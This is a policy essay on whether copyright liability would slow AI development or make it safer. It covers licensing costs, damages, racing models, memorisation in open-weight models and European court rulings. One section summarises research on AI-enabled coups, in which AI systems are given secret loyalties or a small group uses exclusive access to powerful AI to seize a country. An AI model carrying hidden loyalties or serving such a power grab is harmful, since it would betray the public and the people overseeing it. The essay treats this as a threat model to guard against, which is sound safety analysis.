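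OpenAI also kept offering ChatGPT in Germany after losing a copyright case there. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled in GEMA's favour that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and ordered the company to stop storing and reproducing them. OpenAI could appeal the ruling.

Copyright has affected music generators more. When Suno settled with Warner Music in November 2025, it said it would introduce models trained on licensed music in 2026 and retire its existing ones. This is close to what supporters of using copyright to slow AI development want, but Suno was only replacing one song generator with another. Three large record companies control much of the world's commercial music, so a music developer can license most of what it needs in a few negotiations, but those companies can also badly harm it by refusing.

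### Licensing billions of works

A language model has far more potential licensors than a music generator. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, argues that licensing cannot scale to the billions of works in a large training set. Almost everything people write online, including reviews, forum posts and recipes, is under copyright as soon as they write it. No register lists the owners, many of whom are anonymous. Each work contributes so little to a model that finding and paying its author would cost more than the licence is worth.

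If Sag is right, a requirement to license everything would in practice ban the use of most of the web. A developer that wanted a billion web pages and spent $10 per page on identifying and contacting the owner would spend $10 billion before paying for any licences. It would probably buy a few large archives and abandon the rest, including the everyday writing that the Common Pile lacks.

Authors and publishers claimed about 91% of the books in *Bartz*, which suggests that a well-organised scheme can find most of the owners of half a million works. But these were registered books with named authors, and their owners could expect about $3,000 for each one. The lawyers' fees alone came to about $210 per book. Overhead anywhere near that would make a scheme unworkable for web pages, although a voluntary licence should be much cheaper to administer than a lawsuit.

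Rights holders reply that the market for training licences is growing and that developers call licensing impossible mainly because they would rather not pay. They can cite the Third Circuit's finding in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that ROSS had harmed a developing market for training data. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues that the decision threatens generative developers too. Every new licence deal could then make it harder for the next developer to claim that no market exists.

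The same case also illustrates a weakness in this reply. A growing market is little help to a developer that the content's owner regards as a competitor. Thomson Reuters had refused to license Westlaw's content to ROSS, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

Collective licensing could reduce the cost of dealing with many owners. Collecting societies already license music to radio stations this way. In September 2025, a group of websites including Reddit and Yahoo backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets a site publish its price for AI use in a form that crawlers can read. A developer could then pay automatically without negotiating with each site. This answers part of Sag's objection for sites that adopt the standard, but a website doesn't always own what its users write, and the standard doesn't help developers license abandoned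 pages from the people who wrote them.

Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a model's training text would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. The largest developers could afford that. For them, the main obstacle in Sag's argument is therefore the impossibility of finding everyone they would have to pay, rather than the total price. A law that let them pay into a common fund would remove much of this difficulty. It would also make copyright something like a tax, which would take a fixed share of their budget and slow them only to a limited extent.

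### When liability would become severe

Copyright liability could slow even the largest developers considerably if appeals courts made a final ruling that training generative models is not fair use, and trial judges then awarded damages for millions of works or ordered developers to destroy their models. Neither an adverse ruling on fair use nor a large claim would slow them that much on its own.

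The number of works matters more than the amount per work. Suppose rights holders prove a company infringed 10 million registered works. At the statutory minimum, it would owe $7.5 billion, or 58 days of Anthropic's revenue at the May 2026 rate. At the $3,000 per work that Anthropic paid in *Bartz*, it would owe $30 billion, or nearly eight months of revenue. An award of $4,700 per work, less than a sixth of the ordinary maximum, would equal a full year's revenue. At the maximum for wilful infringement, the total would be $1.5 trillion, which no AI developer could pay.

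Several things make the higher figures unlikely. Most web pages are unregistered, so their owners can claim only their actual losses and the developer's profits from the infringement. Plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge to let millions of owners sue as a class, or bring many separate cases. A developer could also argue that it didn't infringe wilfully, since two federal judges had found similar training to be fair use. The Constitution limits statutory damages wholly out of proportion to the offence, though the Supreme Court has rarely had to define that limit.

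The damages trial in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* may give early guidance on how to count and price works used for training. The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* notes that the case now returns to the federal trial court in Delaware. Because ROSS has closed, the trial can't show how paying damages would affect a company that is still operating.

A destruction order could slow a developer more than a fine of the same value. The company would lose the model and perhaps every later model built from it, along with the results of reinforcement learning. It couldn't safely train a replacement on synthetic text from the destroyed model. Retraining would take months even with a lawful dataset ready, and the Common Pile experiments suggest that openly licensed text alone would not be enough to match the lost model's quality. Orders against several leading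 developers at once could delay the whole frontier, which an expensive judgment against one of them would not.

Judges have good reasons to avoid this. They can order the developer to pay a continuing royalty instead, and the public interest would weigh heavily against it when millions of people and businesses depend on the model. They could also suspend an order during an appeal, and Congress could change the law in the meantime.

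Developers still have to consider the possibility, because a 2% chance of having to pay $75 billion has an expected cost of $1.5 billion, the amount Anthropic agreed to pay in *Bartz*. That settlement also kept the case from reaching the appeals courts. A developer that can afford to settle can therefore avoid the ruling it fears most in its own case, unless the rights holders refuse the money.

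## Whether fewer developers would make AI safer

Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz* and kept operating, but a settlement that large would have closed a smaller company. Copyright liability could reduce the number of AI developers even if it hardly slows the largest ones. Whether that would make AI safer depends on which developers drop out and how the rest behave with less competition and more power.

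### Fixed costs and small companies

Defending a copyright suit costs roughly the same whatever the defendant's size, because the lawyers deal with much the same evidence and arguments. Economists call this a fixed cost. A training licence is also a fixed cost if the rights holder charges every developer the same price. Two companies that want to train on the same 500,000 books need the same permissions, even if one is a thousand times richer.

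In this invented example, three developers each face a copyright bill of $1 billion.

| Developer's annual budget | Bill as a share of the budget | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 2% | Pays and carries on almost as before |
| $2 billion | 50% | Cuts its research or looks for new investors |
| $50 million | 2,000% | Closes, or never trains its own model |

Actual bills would vary. A small developer may copy fewer works and owe less in damages, and rights holders may offer start-ups a discount. But even a bill of $25 million would take half the smallest budget and only 0.05% of the largest.

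EFF argues that compulsory licensing would strengthen the technology giants, because only companies with huge collections of their own, or enough money to buy access to someone else's, could still train large models. A rights holder may also be a competitor of the AI developer. Getty Images, which owns hundreds of millions of pictures, asked a court to order the destruction of Stable Diffusion, and soon afterwards introduced an image generator trained on its own library.

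Even where training is fair use, companies may buy licences or settle to avoid the risk of a trial. EFF expects these deals to entrench "the best-funded and earliest-arriving companies". Techdirt's *If Creators Suing AI Companies Over Copyright Win*, an opinion piece, predicts that Google, Meta and OpenAI would pay while smaller companies and open models would suffer. The US Justice Department has also warned of an oligopoly in the OpenAI litigation.

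Copyhype, a blog that defends copyright, replies that data is expensive to collect and clean even without licences, and that the largest companies already have the advantage. For example, Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to build a collection of well-edited text that other companies wouldn't have.

How far EFF is right depends on what the law requires. If developers only need to buy and scan printed books, 500,000 books would cost $10 million, a fifth of the smallest budget in the example. A start-up with patient investors could afford that, but not the $2.5 billion that licences would cost at HarperCollins' price.

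### The closure of ROSS

EFF's main example is ROSS. Students at the University of Toronto started the company in 2014, and it raised $4.3 million in 2015 and another $8.7 million in 2017, according to LawNext's *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down* (2020). Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. That December the founders announced they were closing the business, and their search engine went offline at the end of January 2021.

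In ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020), the founders blamed the lawsuit for the company's closure, writing that litigation was expensive and that they could not raise more money while the case continued. But they also said that insurance would pay their legal costs, which let the company keep defending itself after it stopped trading. The suit therefore seems to have hurt ROSS mainly by scaring off investors and possible buyers.

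ROSS closed because of uncertainty about the lawsuit, before any court had decided whether it had infringed copyright. A month earlier, the judge had asked whether Thomson Reuters was just speculating that ROSS had used its material. Thomson Reuters eventually won on fair use. A large company can wait years for a ruling, but a start-up that needs new investment every year or two often can't.

Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Pioneer ROSS to Close, Marking End of Era* (2020) concluded that the lawsuit had probably pushed ROSS into closing, but that it would have had to merge with another company in the next few years anyway. Its technology was no longer ahead of its rivals', and after six years it appeared to have only about 15 staff.

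ROSS is good evidence that a lawsuit can put a weak company out of business. We can infer little from it about frontier AI, because a search engine for lawyers would not have competed with OpenAI or Google to build the most powerful models.

### Whether compute already limits entry

Most start-ups couldn't build a frontier model even if all their data were free. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by independent experts, put the cost of developing a leading model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly for computing power, skilled staff and data. A company with a budget of $50 million therefore couldn't afford to develop one even without copyright liability.

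Copyright matters more to the company with $2 billion. It can afford the chips for a large training run, but perhaps not the chips and a $1 billion copyright bill. Companies like this form a second tier, with models that are capable but somewhat behind the best. Nonprofit model builders face the same problem with far less money. If copyright reduces the number of developers, the ones that drop out will probably come from this second tier, and the leaders will remain.

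The second tier still matters because some of its members may reach the frontier. Anthropic was a new company in 2021. If it had faced a bill for billions of dollars before it had revenue, there might now be one fewer frontier developer. Liability could therefore limit future competition without affecting today's leaders, but the effect would take years to appear.

### Licences that small companies could afford

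Better licensing could remove much of smaller developers' disadvantage. Collecting societies often charge radio stations a share of their revenue, and a society for AI training could similarly charge developers a share of their budgets. At 2%, the three companies in the example would pay $1 billion, $40 million and $1 million. The smallest would have the same library as the largest, one it could not have assembled alone.

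Such a society would have to accept every developer, even one that competes with a member as ROSS did with Thomson Reuters. It would also need a way to settle claims over past copying. Techdirt expects administration to take much of the money, which would disappoint creators but wouldn't necessarily harm small developers. EFF would rather use antitrust law against the largest companies. An article in Lawfare adds that stronger copyright enforcement is an ineffective way to fight monopoly because some copyright owners are so large.

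The fairer a licensing scheme is to small companies, the fewer of them it will drive out of AI development. An AI-risk advocate who wants copyright to reduce the number of developers would therefore have to prefer the expensive private deals that EFF opposes.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to examine whether more competitors make a disaster more likely. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

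A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability, μ, is high, skill matters more and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose μ and enmity are both 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Two teams begin with the same level of safety, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Each extra win is worth s, the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, so the team gains 0.01 × s. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.01 × 1/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s is 0.5, so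 both teams settle at that level of safety and the risk of disaster is 50%.

With five teams, each would win only a fifth of the time without cutting safety, so the loss from cutting it falls to 0.01 × 1/5. The teams settle at a safety level of 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. In general, with n teams, the risk is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ ≥ en. Halving the enmity between teams therefore reduces the risk as much as halving their number.

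The risk also depends on what the teams know. These figures follow from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity 1, nobody knows any capability | Enmity 0.5, nobody knows any capability | Enmity 0.5, each team knows only its own | Enmity 0.5, everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 72% | 67% |

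More teams raise the risk in every column, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take chances in this version, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

### Which rival drops out

The comparison between two teams and five assumes that all the teams draw their capabilities from the same range, but copyright is more likely to remove companies that are already behind. In the version of the model where every team knows the others' capabilities, removing teams below second place doesn't change safety. The most capable team always wins, and its safety depends only on its lead over the second team. If it took more precautions than that lead allowed, the second team could overtake it by taking a worthwhile risk.

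The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose that enmity is 1 and four teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so its safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If a lawsuit closes the two weakest teams, the risk stays at 80%. If it closes only the second team, the lead grows to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. If it closes the leader instead, the second team leads by 0.3 and the risk is 70%.

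Leading AI companies learn a lot about each other from released models and published test scores, although they keep some work secret. Their situation is probably closer to this version than to one in which companies know nothing about each other. If so, reducing the number of second-tier developers would do little to make the leaders more careful.

The model greatly simplifies the real race. It assumes that there is one winner and a single decision about safety, that precautions always slow a team down, that no government can intervene, and that no losing team can cause a disaster. It also treats the number of teams as given, so it leaves out what happens to the staff, chips and customers of a company that closes. If they go to the leader, its lead may grow, but it may also develop dangerous AI sooner.

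### More recent work on competition

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a later, more detailed economic model of the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A faster lab is more likely to win the market, but it considers only part of the extra danger it creates, because a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' businesses as well as its own.

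In Gan's main scenario, two labs each spend 11% of their computing power on this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three labs, each spends 50%, and the chance is 75%. With four or five, each spends 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81%. Going from three labs to two therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while going from five to four doesn't change it.

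These percentages are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and adjusted the model until three labs raced at the assumed speed. The model also assumes that all labs are equally capable, so it can't show the effect of removing a weak one. And it assumes that the industry is equally dangerous at a given pace, however many labs it has. When Gan instead gave each lab a fixed amount of danger, extra labs no longer always made the others race harder, although the total risk still rose in the cases with up to five labs.

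In the same model, an agreement between labs reduces risk far more than having fewer competitors does. If three labs all followed the pace that was best for them jointly, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. If one lab almost stopped its capability research and the other two were free to race, the chance would fall only to 57%. A copyright judgment that crippled one frontier developer would resemble the second case.

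Reducing the number of developers to two would not end the race if their AI were already far more capable than safety research can handle. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can pause or speed up at any time. When neither firm is ahead, they race in that situation, but both pause if their AI is only slightly more capable than safety research can handle.

An experiment suggests that a lawsuit could even make the company it delays less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Fear of falling behind and the other player's behaviour contributed to unsafe choices, which participants' general attitudes to risk did not fully explain. People playing a game have much less at stake than AI companies, but a developer delayed six months by a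 copyright dispute could also be tempted to skip tests to catch up.

Consolidation can also affect the money available for research. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Their best support for consolidation is the finding that splitting a fixed industry budget among more firms moves money from safety to speed. But in the same model, giving each firm more resources always makes powerful AI arrive sooner, and can raise or lower the chance of doom depending on the number of firms.

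Surviving companies could easily end up with more resources. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out that a few companies with monopoly profits may have more to spend than many companies with small profits. They could also use their buying power to get chips and staff on better terms. If copyright liability forced a developer that had been keeping prices down to close, the leaders might earn enough extra profit to cover their own licence fees.

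*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that competition may lead companies to release AI prematurely to be first, but may also lead them to hold back so that they can learn from a rival's experience. A company with no rivals couldn't learn this way.

### Concentrated power

In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, any AI that works counts as a success, whoever controls it. People who worry about concentrated power disagree, because an AI that faithfully obeyed one company's executives could be a catastrophe for everyone else.

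*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger. Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work. The paper describes how leaders might deploy AI systems loyal only to them, or give systems secret loyalties that persist after the government or army adopts them. A small group might also gain exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

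Having fewer developers makes exclusive access more likely, since fewer outsiders have comparable systems with which to detect or resist a coup. It also creates a conflict between preventing accidents and preventing coups. In the racing model, a leader that is far ahead can take more precautions against accidents, but the same lead would make it easier for the leader to take power.

The conflict is greatest if copyright liability forces out one of the few companies at the frontier. Losing a second-tier developer would matter less, because its models are weaker. It might still matter to a government that wanted an alternative supplier, or to auditors who needed a capable model from an independent company to check the leading developer's work.

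Having several developers is only a partial protection, because their executives could cooperate or one company could suddenly pull ahead. Davidson and his co-authors recommended other safeguards, including inspections for secret loyalties and sharing access to powerful systems among several independent groups. Governments could require these from two companies or from ten. Supporters of a smaller field point out that two would be easier to inspect, but they would have more power to resist.

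### Single points of failure

Relying on a few models can cause serious harm even if nobody misuses them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few models now support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A fault in one of them could cause failures in many places at once. If a hospital's scheduling system, a bank's fraud checks and a city's emergency line all used the same model, one successful attack on it could disrupt all three.

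Copyright liability could worsen this problem by driving second-tier developers out of business, even though losing them would hardly affect the race at the frontier. A hospital doesn't need the most capable model, so a somewhat weaker one from another company could serve as a backup.

But a second supplier helps only if its model fails in different circumstances from the first. The 2026 report warns that separately developed models can share weaknesses because they process information in similar ways. Licensing might make models more alike if every developer bought the same few archives and stopped using the rest of the web. Choi and colleagues found that greater similarity between companies' technologies also makes a race to the bottom more likely.

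## Open-weight models and developers abroad

A hospital that uses an open-weight model as its backup can keep running it even if the developer goes out of business. AI-risk advocates worry about this permanence, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Publishing a model also carries copyright risks that a hosted service partly avoids, so liability might discourage open release. Whether that would make anyone safer depends largely on developers in other countries, especially China.

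### Why publishing a model is riskier

A company that offers a model as a service keeps the parameters, also called weights, on its own servers. Customers only send prompts and receive answers. If the model starts reciting song lyrics, the company can block those answers with a filter or replace the model for every customer at once. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control, because people who download the model can run it without the filter.

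If a model has memorised a novel, a court might also treat the weights as a copy of the novel. A company that hosts its model would then be storing infringing copies on its servers, while a developer that published the weights would distribute another copy with every download.

Fair use could still protect the developer, but the defence may be harder to make for an open model. American courts have often allowed companies to copy works internally, as Google did when it scanned books to build a search index. A developer that gives away or sells the weights is distributing the model itself, so the comparison with internal copying is weaker. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and measures how much of a book a model can contain.

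### How much of a book a model can contain

Authors who sue AI companies often describe language models as giant copying machines. The companies reply that their models hold only statistical patterns. Cooper and colleagues tested these claims on 14 open-weight models, using 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and others used for training. They picked half the books at random. The other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by the authors who sued Meta in *Kadrey*.

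The researchers took a 100-token passage from a book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved ten characters forward and repeated the test until they reached the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* alone produced about 27,000 overlapping passages.

The researchers counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing it. This threshold is stricter than it looks because the model has to get 50 tokens right in a row. A model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the passage about 0.5% of the time. To reach 0.1%, it must give the correct tokens an average chance of about 87%, which is very unlikely for unfamiliar prose.

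Cooper and colleagues checked that the method didn't count lucky guesses as memorization. They tried it on four books published after Meta had trained its models, and on Phi-4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. Almost nothing passed the test except copyright notices and famous quotations, which a model could have learned from websites.

The table gives the share of each book that lay within passages the model could reproduce with at least the stated probability.

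| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost none of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Most of the 200 books tested gave similar results on most models. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. A defendant could cite this average to argue that memorisation is a rare fault, but it obscures a few books, including *1984*, that the model had memorised almost completely.

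These tests give the model half of every passage, so they don't show that someone without the book could get its text from the model. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate all of *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue from its own text, adding a heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. The result was almost identical to the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Cooper and colleagues describe this as an extreme case.

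Memorisation also depends on how a company trains its model. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49% of *The Alchemist* at the 0.1% standard, while models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba could reproduce about 4% and 6%. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicate texts before training. However, tests that use short prompts can greatly underestimate memorisation. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

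### What the downloads could cost

People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from Hugging Face 105,029 times in May 2025. Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume a million downloads since its release and point out that a court might treat each one as an unlawful distribution of *Harry Potter*. They think damages and destruction orders could threaten a developer's existence if its models had memorised enough books.

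Statutory damages would not grow with the number of downloads. If rights holders proved that Meta had distributed a model containing 1,000 registered novels, the total would be between $750,000 and $30 million, or up to $150 million for wilful infringement. Meta could pay any of these sums, but a university consortium probably couldn't pay the higher ones. At the ordinary maximum of $30,000 per book, damages would equal Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement only if the model contained 50,000 books, about a quarter of Books3.

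Authors might also struggle to sue as a group. A class action requires members to have much the same claim, and the study found large differences between books, even books by the same author. Each author might have to test each model separately.

An order to stop distribution could do more damage. A company that had built a product on the model might be liable for its own copy, so its lawyers could tell it to switch to another model. The risk of liability would not deter a criminal from using a copy they had already downloaded.

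No US court has yet accepted the argument that a language model is itself an infringing copy. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the judge in *Kadrey* did not analyse whether the weights were copies, and that he considered memorisation only as a possible source of market harm. The clearest rulings so far come from European courts and conflict with each other.

### The Munich and London rulings

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions within a week. In Munich, GEMA won its case against OpenAI because simple prompts could retrieve song lyrics from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI argued that its models store probabilities, not texts. According to HLC's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court replied that this makes no difference if people can retrieve the lyrics.

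The court also held that the exception for text and data mining covers only copies made for analysis, which excludes lyrics that remain in the finished model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* adds that the court recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a model but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. This might require filters, licences or retraining.

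OpenAI has appealed, and the case is pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the ruling rests on a misunderstanding, because models learn statistical relationships and don't keep copies that anyone can call up. The extraction study suggests that models do keep retrievable copies of a few books, though not of most.

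The same Munich court extended its reasoning to Suno's music generator in July 2026. It found that two versions of Suno's model contained six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", according to the court's announcement, which DATEV republished. When GEMA entered only the lyrics, title and musical style, the model produced recognisable music. The court also held that merely offering the model to the public infringed copyright. If other courts apply this to downloads, a developer could be liable for publishing a model before anyone uses it to reproduce a song. The Suno ruling isn't final either.

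The High Court in London rejected Getty Images' copyright claim against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty had also sued over the training itself, but it dropped that claim during the trial because Stability's witnesses gave convincing evidence that all the training took place on servers outside the UK, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*.

Getty's remaining claim was about importing and distributing the finished model. UK law forbids dealing in an "infringing copy", which can include an imported article if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains that the judge accepted that an article can be intangible, as a model is. But the article must contain a copy of the work. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, reports that the claim failed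 because, on the evidence, Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained or stored Getty's pictures.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the Munich court found that the model before it contained the works, while the London court found that the model before it didn't. A British judge who saw evidence like the evidence about Llama and *Harry Potter* could therefore follow the London ruling and still find that a model was an infringing copy.

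Getty's appeal could make British law much stricter. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy, and a High Court judge gave it permission to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", according to Tobitt (2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026. If Getty wins, removing duplicates from the training data would no longer protect a developer, because liability would not depend on memorisation.

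A developer that hosts its model can avoid some copyright liability in Germany and Britain by keeping the model on servers elsewhere. The Munich order forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI could comply with that part by running its models in another country, although it would still have to block the lyrics in its answers. In the Getty case, only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion entered the UK. The web version stayed on foreign servers, so Taylor Wessing (2026) presumes that it would be lawful even if Getty won. A developer that publishes weights can't keep them out of either country so easily, because its users decide where to store them.

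### Whether liability reduces proliferation

Some AI-risk advocates might count this in copyright's favour. The main danger specific to open-weight models is proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more people. Liability for memorised text falls more heavily on publishing a model than on building one, so a developer might keep the model on its own servers, where it could watch for misuse.

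Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In a finding from October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

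These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on an online forum, compares public tests with private ones and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a four-month gap would be nearly eight months. However, private testers often run open models through outside hosts, and poor hosting may make those models look worse. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, puts the gap on Epoch's index since DeepSeek's release of R1 at three to seven months. It warns that standard tests give models very simple tools, while developers train them to use more elaborate software.

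Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. The top open-weight model in Epoch's cybersecurity ranking is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. SiliconANGLE reported that in a comparison Xiaomi cited in September 2026, the three highest open-weight scores on another combined index belonged to Xiaomi itself, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, all Chinese companies.

This greatly weakens the case that American copyright liability reduces proliferation. To delay criminals' access to a dangerous ability, liability has to deter whoever would first publish an open-weight model that has it. Suppose closed models can find serious software flaws by January, the best Chinese open-weight model by July, and the best American one by September. Criminals still get the ability in July if a lawsuit stops only the American release, but they have to wait until September if it stops only the Chinese one.

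American courts have some influence over Chinese models. A website such as Hugging Face risks losing its legal protection from damages if it ignores a valid complaint about infringing material. A publisher that found its novels inside a Chinese model could therefore try to have the model removed. But Chinese websites such as ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, could still offer it, and users could share copies directly. Businesses would be more likely than criminals to stop using the model.

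Memorisation may not be a greater legal problem for Chinese developers than for American ones. In the extraction study, the models from DeepSeek and Alibaba contained far less of *The Alchemist* than Meta's did, so a ban on distributing models that contain memorised books would have affected Meta's most. Those models are now old, however, and their successors may behave differently.

### Would fewer open releases make AI safer?

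If liability did deter the leading publishers of open-weight models, it could give defenders more time. Suppose software companies need nine months to repair the flaws that a new generation of models can find. If open-weight models were six months behind closed ones, attackers would have three months to use them before the repairs were finished, but if the lag were ten months, the repairs would be finished first. During the lag, the developers of closed models could ban suspicious customers and improve their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that open-weight models are easier to strip of safeguards and to use without monitoring.

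But fewer open releases would also concentrate power and remove backup models, just as losing developers would. Defenders would lose tools they could adapt and run privately, and outside safety researchers would have fewer models whose inner workings they could examine. These losses might be worth accepting for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but they are harder to justify if the only problem with a model is that it can reproduce copyrighted books such as *Harry Potter*.

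The copyright risk of releasing an open-weight model does not depend on how dangerous the model is. Cooper and colleagues could extract almost no copyrighted book text from Phi-4, an open-weight model, so Microsoft faces little risk from claims about memorised books. If Microsoft made Phi-4 much better at hacking without adding such books, the copyright risk would stay low. Liability might happen to keep a dangerous model closed, but the developer could also remove duplicate training data to reduce memorisation and publish an equally dangerous model. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for copyright to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones, though they would not protect every open model regardless of how its developer trained it.

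### The competitiveness argument

Opponents of strict copyright often argue that it would hand the lead in AI to China. The US Department of Justice made a version of this argument to Judge Stein on 1 September 2026, in its *Statement of Interest of the United States*. It told him that AI will be critical to national security and that the country needs an industry able to set the standard for how the world uses it. Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes in on Fair Use and AI* summarises the department's warning that a ruling against fair use would give foreign rivals an advantage and choke off scientific progress.

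The department also warned that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the department's objection to "an oligopoly on LLM training due to licensing entry barriers". The department described those barriers as large subsidies for old media companies.

The government rarely files such statements in private lawsuits. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) calls this one a huge victory for OpenAI and the AI industry, but notes that the judge is free to ignore it. The Justice Department asked the judge to consider training separately from what models later produce. A judge could accept that view of training and still hold a developer liable for distributing memorised text, so the statement offers less help to developers that publish their weights.

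The small gap between the leading models strengthens the argument about China. In the earlier example of a fast-growing developer, copyright costs of 10% of the budget caused a delay of about eight weeks, nearly half of the four-month lag that Epoch measured. Costs of half the budget caused a one-year delay, three times the lag. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, and Chinese companies may have stronger unpublished models. But *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the Houston Law Review, also concludes that the American lead is not secure.

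This matters for safety as well as national power. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a leader that knows its rivals are close takes fewer precautions. If copyright slowed only American developers, they might cut safety work to protect their remaining lead. If they lost the lead, their safety commitments and American law would have less influence over the most capable models.

The argument depends partly on assumptions about licence costs that don't fit together well. If the largest American companies can afford licences, the harm to national security is probably small, and the main harm is that smaller companies can't compete. If even the largest can't afford them, the harm to national security could be severe, but no group of large licensed companies would exist to form an oligopoly.

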